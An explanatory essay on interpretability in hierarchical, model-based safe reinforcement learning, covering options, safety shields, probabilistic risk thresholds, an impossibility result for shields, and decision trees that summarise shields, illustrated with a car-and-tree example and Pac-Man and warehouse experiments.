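# Interpretability of hierarchical, model-based safe reinforcement learning agents

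## Background: agents, models, options and shields

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The learned rule for choosing actions is usually stored in a neural network, which people cannot read like a list of instructions. Training also does not make the agent safe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent must try actions to learn what they do, and that penalising unsafe actions does not guarantee that it will stop choosing them.

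Designers have responded by adding structure to agents. A hierarchical agent splits its task into subtasks. A model-based agent works with an explicit or learned representation of its environment. A shield, a component outside the agent's decision rule, blocks actions that could lead to harm. Designers use these methods mainly to improve performance and safety. The methods may also let a person understand why the agent acts as it does and why some actions are unavailable to it, but that depends on details that a small example can show.

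Suppose a car is driving along a single lane towards a fallen tree. The lane is divided into cells, and the car moves at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the program controlling the car can brake (speed falls by one), hold its speed, or accelerate (speed rises by one, up to three). The car then advances by its new speed. It should reach the last free cell before the tree quickly, and it must not hit the tree.

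### States, policies and two ways of learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states, its actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, a state is a distance and a speed. On a dry road, braking at a distance of ten cells and speed three always leads to a distance of eight cells and speed two. The reward might be −1 for every step until the car stands in the last free cell, and −100 for a collision.

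A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, define in the standard way as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

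There are two routes to such a policy. A model-free agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of return, directly from experience. Q-learning, a common method, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $b$ stands for any action available in the next state $s'$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. After enough trials the car has a number for braking at ten cells and a number for holding, and it takes the action with the higher number. Neither number shows where the action leads. A model-based agent is given or learns the transition probabilities and rewards, and it computes with them before it acts. Klissarov and colleagues call this planning. The agent's designers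 can run the model forward to see the predicted consequence of an action the car did not take.

An agent described as "model-based" may have its model in a different component from the one that chooses its actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a simplified model of the environment and assume very little about how the learner works internally, so the learner can be a model-free network. Inspecting the model in such a system shows why the shield blocks an action, but very little about how the network chooses among the remaining actions.

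### Options: actions that last

Hierarchical agents need a unit of behaviour larger than a single action, and the usual one is the option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by three components: an initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ of states in which the option may start, an inner policy $\pi$ that picks the actions while it runs, and a termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. In the paper's example of opening a door, the option may start where there is a door, the policy controls reaching for the knob and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open.

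The car could have two options. "Cruise" can start when the car is moving and the tree is more than nine cells away. It holds the speed and ends when nine cells or fewer remain. "Stop" can start at any speed above zero, brakes at every step and ends when the car stands still. A high-level policy chooses between the options, and the chosen option selects the action at each step. If the car starts thirty cells from the tree at speed three, "cruise" runs for seven steps and "stop" then runs for three, so the high-level policy chooses at the start and again after seven steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) states more generally that high-level decisions can fall at irregular intervals because each option keeps control until it ends.

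A decision process whose steps vary in length in this way is a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that any MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is one. This holds because where an option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects depend only on the option and the state in which it began. The high-level policy can therefore treat an option much like an action with a random duration. This also makes planning with options possible, since a model of "stop" needs to give only the discounted probability of each end state and the expected reward along the way, not the steps in between.

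When an agent uses options, its actions depend on the running option as well as the state. At twelve cells and speed three, the car holds its speed if "cruise" is running and brakes if "stop" is running. Sutton and colleagues illustrate the general point with a robot that picks up an object or puts one down and may need different movements in the same intermediate position. A log used to explain the agent's actions has to include the running option, because states and actions alone would look inconsistent.

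The level of detail in an explanation also matters. Planning and learning over options treat each option as an opaque unit, but its inner policy is an ordinary policy over actions and can be studied like any other. Sutton and colleagues make use of this by letting the agent abandon an option partway when switching has higher value. "Cruise" then describes what the car is doing now, and an observer can no longer infer that the car will keep cruising until nine cells remain.

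A small set of options shortens plans but can lack actions that the task needs. Sutton and colleagues show both effects in a grid of four rooms with options that lead to the doorways. With single actions, correct value estimates spread outward from the goal by one cell per round of computation. With the doorway options and a goal in a doorway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner also needed single actions to reach it.

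### Safety specifications and shields

A safety specification is a formal statement of what must not happen. In the example, it is "the distance to the tree is always greater than zero". Alshiekh and colleagues give the exact condition: every violation must be detectable within a finite initial part of the run, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. "The valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds" meets this condition, but "the car eventually reaches its destination" does not, because the car could still arrive no matter how long it has been driving.

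A shield enforces the specification step by step. Its designers compute it from the specification and a model of the environment, commonly by working backwards from the forbidden states. At speed two, even braking moves the car one cell, so a car one cell from the tree will hit it. At speed three, braking moves the car two cells and leaves it at speed two, where it needs two more cells to stop safely, so it must start at least four cells away. The shield allows exactly those actions after which the car can still stop in time. The table gives the smallest distance, in cells, at which the shield allows each action.

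| Speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | not available |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | not available | 1 | 2 |

The shield therefore forbids the car from holding its speed when it is six cells from the tree at speed three. Holding would not cause a collision on that step, but it would leave the car three cells from the tree. Braking on the next step would leave it one cell away, and it would hit the tree on the third. Because the shield prevents this collision, a passenger would see the car brake on an empty stretch of road without seeing the reason.

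This shield fits in a table of ten numbers, but other shields are larger. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose specification has four short clauses: the tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and the inflow valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. Combining the specification with a model of the tank gives a structure of 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and up to two litres can flow in each second. The number 93 is not in the specification, so a reader has to reconstruct it. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle models with billions of states. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the shield itself as needing explanation, because its automatically computed decisions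 are often about as hard to interpret as those of the learned system it guards.

When no action is entirely safe, a probabilistic shield can allow those whose risk stays below a threshold.

Shields also differ in whether they act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from the most permissive strategy that keeps the system safe, so the two can allow exactly the same actions. They still differ for interpretability, because the executed action can have a different source. With a pre-shield, the policy makes the final choice, though at six cells and speed three the list contains only one action. With a post-shield, the executed action may come from the shield alone. In the construction of Alshiekh and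 colleagues, the substitute is an arbitrary but fixed safe action unless the agent has ranked its preferences, so if several safe actions were available, there may be no further reason why the car took that one.

Training can widen the gap between an agent's policy and its behaviour. When the shield replaces an action, the designers may penalise the proposed action or assign it the reward that the substitute earned. If they assign it that reward, as Alshiekh and colleagues observe, unsafe actions can become part of an optimal policy because the agent is not penalised for proposing them. The car's network might keep proposing to hold its speed at five cells while the shield brakes every time, so an accurate explanation of the network would misdescribe how the car behaves.

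Shielding terms vary between papers. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses "pre-shield" for a shield present during training and "post-shield" for one added afterwards, regardless of whether the agent or the shield makes the final choice. In its experiments, which include cruise control, training with the shield in place gave better results. An agent shielded only after training may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield must keep overriding.

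### What there is to explain, and how to measure it

A passenger might ask why the car braked at eight cells, where the shield allowed it to hold its speed. This question is about the policy. The passenger might also ask what would have happened if the car had held its speed, which is about the dynamics model, or why the car is not allowed to hold its speed at six cells, which is about the safety constraint (the specification and the shield computed from it). A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, the table answers the question about six cells but doesn't help explain why the car braked at eight.

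A component is interpretable by construction, and serves as its own explanation, if a person can read the form in which it works, such as a short list of rules. A post-hoc explanation, such as a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, is produced after training and describes a component that is not readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) extends this distinction from policies to MDPs, which may be readable from the start or become so through a later transformation. Usage of these terms also varies. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) reports that one influential author equates explanation with post-hoc interpretability, while another treats explainability and interpretability as the same thing.

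Researchers commonly measure the size of an explanation, such as the number of nodes in a tree. Size is easy to compute and compare, and Rieder and colleagues report trees several orders of magnitude smaller than the shields they explain. A small tree is easier to read than a large one, but its size does not show whether it is accurate or whether readers draw the right conclusion from it.

Fidelity measures how accurately an explanation describes what the component does. It is often the share of states in which the two agree, but a high share can mislead. Suppose the car's policy at speed three brakes at eight cells or fewer and holds everywhere else on a road of 100 cells. The rule "at speed three, always hold" agrees with the policy at 92 of the 100 distances but leaves out all of the braking. The agreement that counts is in the states where a mistake would matter, and an average over all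 states can hide disagreement there.

The remaining measure is how well people perform when given the explanation. Under one definition collected in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a method is interpretable if a user can predict its result correctly and efficiently. Studies with participants are slow and expensive. In *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) list as an open question how to define and measure the interpretability of policies rigorously without such studies. Until someone answers it, size and fidelity remain indirect evidence of understanding.

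### The case for structure, and four questions to put to it

The common argument that hierarchy and explicit models make agents easier to understand rests on three premises, and each can fail separately.

One reason hierarchical agents may be easier to interpret is that their subtasks have meanings. Klissarov and colleagues contrast the forces at a robot's joints, from which an observer can learn almost nothing, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor". Such names help when they are accurate. Klissarov and colleagues add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. An option in their formalism may be only an index or a learned vector, with no name. Saulières notes that the original purpose of hierarchy was to improve performance and generalisation. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies in his survey, he counts 12 that focus on interpretability.

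Another premise is that a model can be inspected. This is true of the car, whose dynamics can be stated in one sentence. But a neural network that predicts the next state is also a dynamics model, and it is as opaque as a neural policy. A large model is hard to inspect even when every entry is legible. Designers can shrink a model by removing details that are irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature and the destination in Könighofer and colleagues' example of a delivery drone. The smaller model is easier to read and still sufficient for the shield, but it cannot be used to explain why the drone flew where it did, because it omits the destination.

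The argument also assumes that constraints are separate from reward. If the only protection against a crash is a reward of −100, safety and speed are combined in one sum, and it takes work to find out how much risk the policy accepts to save a second. A shield keeps them separate because its specification does not depend on the learning objective. This seems the strongest of the premises for the specification itself, but it is weaker for behaviour. A policy trained behind a shield has adapted to it, and designers can also feed the shield's decisions back into the reward, which leaves the specification separate but the trained agent's behaviour only partly so.

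These doubts lead to four questions about any system. What can a person read in it? Does what they read describe the component that selects actions? Is it still accurate if the model is wrong? Has anyone tested it with people?

In the car example, a person can read the whole shield table, but the table explains only some of the car's actions and can be wrong. At six cells from the tree and speed three, the shield leaves braking as the only action, so the table explains why the car brakes. At eight cells, the policy chooses the action, and the table doesn't explain its choice. If the road is wet and each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, the table is still readable but no longer correct. It allows the car to hold its speed of three at seven cells, after which the car avoids the tree only if its next three attempts to brake all succeed. The chance of a collision is then $1 - 0.9^3$,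 or about 27%.

Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and they recommend a fallback, such as braking, for states in which the shield has no safe action. The construction of Alshiekh and colleagues has no such fallback for a wrong model. Once the environment departs from the model, the construction treats every continuation as safe, so the shield no longer blocks any action.

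A fair test with people would give some participants the table and others only the rule that the car must not hit the tree. Each participant would then get a speed and a distance, say two and five, and name the actions the shield allows. In this example, the correct answer is brake and hold.

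## Blocking risky actions: Pac-Man and warehouse robots

On a wet road, no shield can rule out a collision once the car is moving towards the tree, because any attempt to brake could fail. A shield that accepts only risk-free actions would then block every action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) proposed a shield that compares how risky the available actions are. They circulated a first version in 2018 and published the conference version as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Later researchers have extended the method or used it as a baseline.

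The method has two test cases. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. In a simulated warehouse, the agent drives one of several forklifts. Jansen and colleagues call the ghosts and the other forklifts adversaries, meaning anything that moves and that the agent does not control.

### From observed moves to risks

The designers first learn how each adversary moves. They represent the maze or warehouse as a graph, with positions as nodes and possible moves as edges, and count the adversary's moves in small practice maps. Counting separately for every position of the agent would take too much data, so they sort the agent's positions into zones as seen from the adversary, such as "near, to the north". If $h(v,v',c)$ is the number of times the adversary moved from $v$ to $v'$ while the agent was in zone $c$, the estimated probability of that move is

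$$B(v' \mid v,c) = \frac{h(v,v',c)}{\sum_{w} h(v,w,c)}$$

Suppose a ghost reached a junction 100 times while Pac-Man was near and to the north, and it turned left 60 times, right 30 times and went straight 10 times. The model gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It treats turning back as impossible because the ghost never did so.

The designers then build a reduced MDP that contains only what matters for safety, namely where each agent is and whose turn it is to move. It leaves out the dots, the packages and the rewards. Each dot can be present or absent, so including it would double the number of states. For one Pac-Man maze, the reduced model has about $10^{12}$ states and the full model about $10^{50}$.

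A model checker computes the risk of each action in the reduced model. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in every collision state, and $V_0$ is 0 in all other states. For the remaining cases,

$$\text{risk}_k(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s') \qquad V_k(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_k(s,a)$$

Value iteration applies these equations for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, up to the horizon, which is the number of steps the designers want to look ahead.

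The car on the wet road illustrates this calculation. With one cell left and a speed of one, the car crashes if its next attempt to brake fails, so the risk is 0.1. With two cells left and a speed of two, a failed attempt causes a crash and a successful one leaves the car with one cell and a speed of one, so the risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. With four cells left and a speed of three, the risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.19 = 0.271$, the 27% found earlier. Working back to seven cells and a speed of three gives a risk of 0.271 if the car holds its speed and about 0.037 if it brakes.

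The Pac-Man experiments use a horizon of 10 steps. Jansen and colleagues keep it short because the probability of a collision over unlimited time is often one whatever the agent does, and because errors in the learned model accumulate over longer horizons. The risk of an action is therefore the probability that a ghost catches Pac-Man within the horizon if Pac-Man takes that action now and then moves as safely as possible.

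Even the reduced model is too large to check all at once. The designers run a separate calculation for each decision, on a model of roughly a million states limited to what the agents can reach within the horizon. They also compute the risk from each adversary separately and combine the results, assuming that collisions with different ghosts are statistically independent.

### A rule relative to the safest action

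Once the risks are known, the shield allows an action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s,a')$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and $\delta$ is 0.3. The lowest risk is 0.02. Multiplying the other two by 0.3 gives 0.015 and 0.06, so the shield allows the actions with risks of 0.02 and 0.05 and blocks the one with a risk of 0.20. A higher $\delta$ makes the shield stricter. At 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at 0 it allows everything.

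Jansen and colleagues introduce $\delta$ as the amount by which an action may increase the probability of a violation, which sounds like a difference, but their formal definition uses a ratio. If $\delta = 0.3$ were a permitted difference, all three actions in the example would pass, since the riskiest, at 0.20, is only 0.18 above the lowest risk. A person who sees "$\delta = 0.3$" in a shield's settings therefore has to know whether the rule uses a ratio or a difference.

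The ratio rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it is strictest when the agent has a perfectly safe action and most lenient when even the safest action is dangerous. If the safest action has no risk, the right-hand side is zero and the shield blocks every action with any risk, even one in a million. If the safest action has a risk of 0.5 and $\delta$ is also 0.5, the shield allows every action, including one that is certain to cause a collision.

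The case of zero risk also makes the shield sensitive to small errors in the model. If two actions have risks of 0.001 and 0.003 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the shield allows both. But if a rare ghost move never occurred on the practice maps, the estimated risk of the safer action might be 0. The shield would then block the other action, even though that action's estimate had not changed.

Designers can avoid both odd results with a fixed threshold. In the review by Könighofer and colleagues, which shares four authors with the original paper, an action is safe if its risk is at most that threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the same rule, but if every action exceeds the threshold, its shield allows only the least risky ones. With a threshold of 0.05, this shield would allow an action with a one-in-a-million risk, and an agent whose safest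 action has a risk of 0.5 would have to take that action.

### The Pac-Man and warehouse experiments

Jansen and colleagues compared the same learning agent with and without a shield over 300 training games. Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot, lost 1 point for each step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 if a ghost caught it. The agent used a form of Q-learning with only three features of the game as input: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away.

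| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze. The scores are averages over training, when an agent without a shield loses many games while exploring, so they show how much the shield helps during learning but little about the policies that longer training would produce.

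In the largest maze, the shielded agent scored far better but still won essentially no games. Because a game ends only when Pac-Man has cleared the maze or a ghost has caught it, the ghosts must have caught it almost every time. An average score of 340 after a 500-point penalty means that it collected at least 84 dots on average. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also contribute. When Pac-Man is in a corridor between two ghosts, it can escape either one by moving towards the other, so both risks can look low.

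In the warehouse, the forklift earned 20 points for loading or delivering a package, with the same step cost, final bonus and collision penalty as in Pac-Man. The experiment varied how many crossings the shield covered. Without a shield, the agent averaged −186 points and completed 16% of its runs. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit, where traffic is heaviest, raised the average to −27.6 and the completion rate to 31%. Shielding eight crossings raised them to 420 and 71%, and shielding more than eight made little difference.

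To interpret an allowed action, a reader needs to know whether the shield covered that location. At a shielded crossing, an allowed action has passed a check, but everywhere else all actions are available because nobody computed their risks. A record that lists only the blocked actions would make the two cases look the same.

### What a person can read

A person can learn more from inspecting a shield of this kind than from inspecting a learned network. Each action in a shielded state has a risk with a definite meaning that does not depend on the reward, and the specification is a separate statement that people can read and dispute. In videos of their experiments, Jansen and colleagues coloured the available moves green, orange or red according to this risk. They do not report testing whether the colours helped viewers predict or understand the agent's behaviour.

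A risk of 0.20 for turning left does not show which ghost is dangerous or how it would reach Pac-Man. The shield is also a large lookup table. Computing it for the largest maze took 269,426 model-checking runs and about five and a half hours on one processor core. A person can look up a single entry but cannot read through the whole table to learn what the shield does in general, which is why other researchers have tried to summarise shields as decision trees. In these experiments, the agent's policy uses three features and may well be easier to understand than the shield.

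If the agent stops making progress, the method of Jansen and colleagues lowers the shield's $\delta$ setting to allow more actions, then restores it when progress resumes. The same move in the same position can therefore be blocked at one time and allowed at another, so a log has to record the current $\delta$ for readers to understand the decision later.

Some shields leave no complete table to inspect. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute risks while the agent is running, for the decisions it could face next. They tested this on a two-player version of Snake. Computing risks this way avoids the long calculation in advance, but an auditor can examine only the situations that someone chooses to simulate. In most of their experiments, policies learned behind a shield behaved less safely than policies learned without one, even when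 the designers penalised the agent for each blocked action, so the shield had to stay in place after training.

Current tools make the model easier to read than the table. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is a Python library built on Tempest. They believe Tempest is the only available tool for computing shields in probabilistic environments. A user supplies a model, a safety property such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a threshold. For a family of small grid worlds, the library also writes the model automatically in the PRISM modelling language, with named formulas for regions of the grid and explicit probabilities for slipping. A person can check these lines against the grid, but the user doesn't have to look at them.

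In one of these worlds, an agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained it with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and with no shield, averaging five runs of each. Both shields kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava and left only a few violations. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The tool has to list every state of the model explicitly, which for now limits it to small environments.

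All of these risk estimates are only as accurate as the model used to compute them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines shields whose transition probabilities are learned. Not every probabilistic shield allows or blocks individual actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) combines the original policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy.

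### Small risks can add up

Even if the model is exactly right, the agent's total risk can exceed the shield's threshold. The risk of each action is calculated assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield doesn't make it do so. Suppose a shortcut causes a collision 8% of the time and a detour has no risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.1 allows the shortcut. If the agent faces this choice four times and always takes the shortcut, its total risk is $1 - 0.92^4$, or about 28%, although each action was within the limit.

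Könighofer and colleagues discuss a case like this in their review and accept the result. The alternative is to count the risks that the agent has already taken. They consider this hard to compute, and conservative because it restricts an agent for dangers it has avoided. This view has some merit, since an agent that has survived a shortcut is no closer to a collision than one that took the detour. But a shield that doesn't count past risks cannot guarantee that the risk of the whole run stays below the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold. By their definitions this is true of each action, but it may not be true of the whole run unless the threshold is zero.

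Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask what is needed to limit the risk of the whole run. One of their examples has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can take a risky action, which fails with probability 0.1, or a safe one, which never fails. The last stage has an unavoidable failure probability of 0.1. If the failure probability of the whole run may not exceed 0.2, the agent can take one risky action, for a total of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, but two would bring the total to 0.271. Whether the risky action is acceptable at the second stage therefore depends on what the agent did at the first, even though the state is the same.

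A shield that remembers the agent's history can handle this example. Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general.

### Why no shield can do both

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the limit and never interfere with an agent whose policy already respects it. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero, but Heck and colleagues show that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both.

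Their proof uses a process that begins with a fair coin toss. Heads leads to one room and tails to another, and each room has a button that causes a crash and a door that leads to safety. The limit on the probability of a crash is 0.5. (The rooms are an illustration; the original has abstract states and actions.) Three policies matter:

- Press the button after heads and take the door after tails. The risk is 0.5, which is within the limit.
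- Take the door after heads and press the button after tails. The risk is again 0.5.
- Press the button in both rooms. The risk is 1.

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow the button after heads, because the agent may be following the policy that takes the door after tails. It must also allow the button after tails, because the agent may be following the policy that takes the door after heads. An agent that presses the button in both rooms is then never blocked, and it crashes with certainty. To prevent this, a shield has to block the button in at least one room, which interferes with a safe policy.

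The limit applies to both outcomes of the coin toss together, but the shield receives only the outcome that occurred. Access to the history does not help, because the history does not show what the agent would have done in the other room. The argument would not apply to a shield that could read the agent's entire policy in advance, but the framework defines a shield as receiving only the history and the current choice. Shields also face this restriction in practice when the policy is a network that keeps changing during training.

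### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

No shield can meet both demands, so Heck and colleagues construct several that each relax one of them. Two of these shields make different assumptions about the paths the agent did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on all other paths. It gives the agent a budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, and charges each choice against it:

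$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\text{risk}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

Here $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$, and the bracketed term is the extra risk of the chosen action compared with the safest one. In the three-stage example, the budget is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. A risky action at the first stage uses 0.09 of the budget, so the shield allows it. A second risky action would use another $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and exceed the budget, so the shield blocks it. If the agent chooses the safe action first, the shield allows the risky one at the second stage.

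The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about all other paths and about the agent's later choices. It starts from the highest possible risk, 0.271 in the example, and blocks all but the safest actions until the agent's choices have lowered that risk to the limit. It therefore blocks a risky action at the first stage. The safe action lowers the highest possible risk to 0.19, and the shield then allows the risky action at the second stage.

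Each shield has one of the two ideal properties. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but in the coin-toss example it allows the agent to press the button in both rooms, since each press uses exactly the 0.5 budget. The pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but it blocks the button in both rooms and so interferes with safe policies.

A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield lets the agent press the button only after heads, and another only after tails. Others let the agent press it in both rooms with limited probability, for instance up to 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other. The same model and limit are therefore compatible with many shields that treat particular actions differently.

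Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but the proof doesn't show how to compute one, so they work towards one incrementally. An offline version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of an agent's past choices. It permits each choice if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit. An online version does the same after every episode, so it may block a choice the first time and allow it in the next episode. The order of the log matters because permitting one choice can leave too little of the allowed risk to permit a later one.

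They tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. In each, they used three agents (one that pursued reward and ignored safety, one trained to be cautious and one that acted at random) and three limits. The table shows selected results for the reward-seeking agent. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive shield is a version of the $\delta$-shield that limits the difference between risks, and the memoryless shield is an offline shield that ignores history.

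| Environment and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive $\delta$ | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Smaller drone grid, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Larger drone grid, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

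In the power-management problem, the additive shield allowed every action, and the agent reached almost ten times the limit. The shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and limit. On the larger drone grid, it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the offline shield, but its design did not guarantee this. The original ratio rule was too conservative. All four environments had a policy with no risk, so for every value of $\delta$ the shield blocked every risky choice, as the classical shield did. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive one.

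The new shields need more data and memory. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, although about 40,000 steps gave nearly the same result in most cases. Memory use stayed below 500 megabytes. The shields solve the problem of accumulating risk, but all their guarantees assume that the designers know the MDP exactly and may not hold if the model is wrong.

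### When "unsafe here" is not the whole reason

Heck and colleagues do not discuss explanation, but their results seem to matter for explaining blocked actions. People naturally explain a blocked action by its situation, as in "turning left is unsafe here". This explanation is complete for a classical shield, at least within the model, because the shield's decision depends only on the state, but it can leave out the deciding fact when a shield limits the risk of a whole run.

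In the three-stage example, the shield may block the risky action because the agent has already used its budget. An accurate explanation would be "this would be acceptable if you had not taken a risk earlier". The coin toss example is harder to explain. Suppose a saturated shield blocks the button after tails. The button is no more dangerous there than after heads, and the agent has done nothing to lose the permission. The shield blocks it because it allows the button after heads, in a room that this agent has never visited. If the designers built the shield from a log, it may allow the button after heads rather than tails because a press after heads came first in the log.

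Memoryless shields help somewhat, because a person can look up which actions are allowed using only the current state. Restricting the shield in this way reduced the share of allowed choices from 66% to 24% in the smaller drone grid, but had almost no effect on it in the power-management problem. Even a memoryless shield may block an action in one state because of what it allows in another, so a person would need to see both entries to understand why.

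## Decision trees that explain a shield

A decision tree can hold the same information as a shield's lookup table in a shorter form. Each inner node contains a yes-or-no question about the state, and each leaf contains an answer. The reader starts at the top and follows the branches to a leaf. Rieder and colleagues use such trees to explain shields.

For example, a tree with two questions and three leaves can represent the speed-two row of the dry-road table for a car at least two cells from the obstacle. The leaves are all three actions at seven cells or more, brake or hold at four to six cells, and brake only at two or three cells.

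### Why sets of actions make trees large

Researchers used decision trees for controllers before anyone applied them to shields in this way. A controller is a computed table of the actions that achieve a goal in each state. The tool *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) converts such tables into trees. At each node, its algorithm picks the question that best separates states with different actions. It then repeats this for each group until all the states in a group have the same actions. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so the tool relies on heuristics. The resulting trees reproduce the table in every state, whereas trees in machine learning usually generalise from a sample and make some mistakes.

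A decision tree that explains a shield must predict the set of actions the shield allows in each state, while a tree for a policy that picks one action per state only has to predict that action. With five actions there are 32 possible sets, and the tree must separate two states even if they differ only in whether the shield allows one rarely used action.

A designer can shrink a controller's tree by discarding some of the allowed actions, a technique called determinisation. At speed two, the dry-road shield allows braking at every distance of two cells or more. A tree that only has to keep one safe action per state therefore needs no decision nodes for these states, only a leaf labelled "brake". This tree is safe, but the car would always stop. Using determinisation, the 2020 tool produced trees with fewer than ten decision nodes in 5 of 10 case studies.

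In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) show that determinisation can remove useful behaviour. In their example, a car should follow another car closely without hitting it. The controller's table has 300,000 lines, and standard algorithms turn it into a tree of 987 nodes. Determinisation cuts the tree to 3 nodes, but the car then just slows to its minimum speed instead of staying close. They then took questions from the equations of motion and found an 11-node tree that keeps every allowed action. This tree was so easy to read that they found a bug in the original model.

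Determinising a shield would turn the tree into the policy and leave the agent with nothing to choose. According to Rieder and colleagues, a single tree for a shield is often too large to read because it must keep whole sets of actions.

Another way to get a small tree is to change the policy. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, distinguish finding a tree for a fixed policy from finding the best policy that fits in a small tree. In one slippery maze, the fastest policy averages 12.8 steps and needs a tree with four questions on its longest path, while a policy that averages 13.3 steps needs a tree with only two. For a model with 1.5 million states, they reduced a tree from 236 inner nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of its performance.

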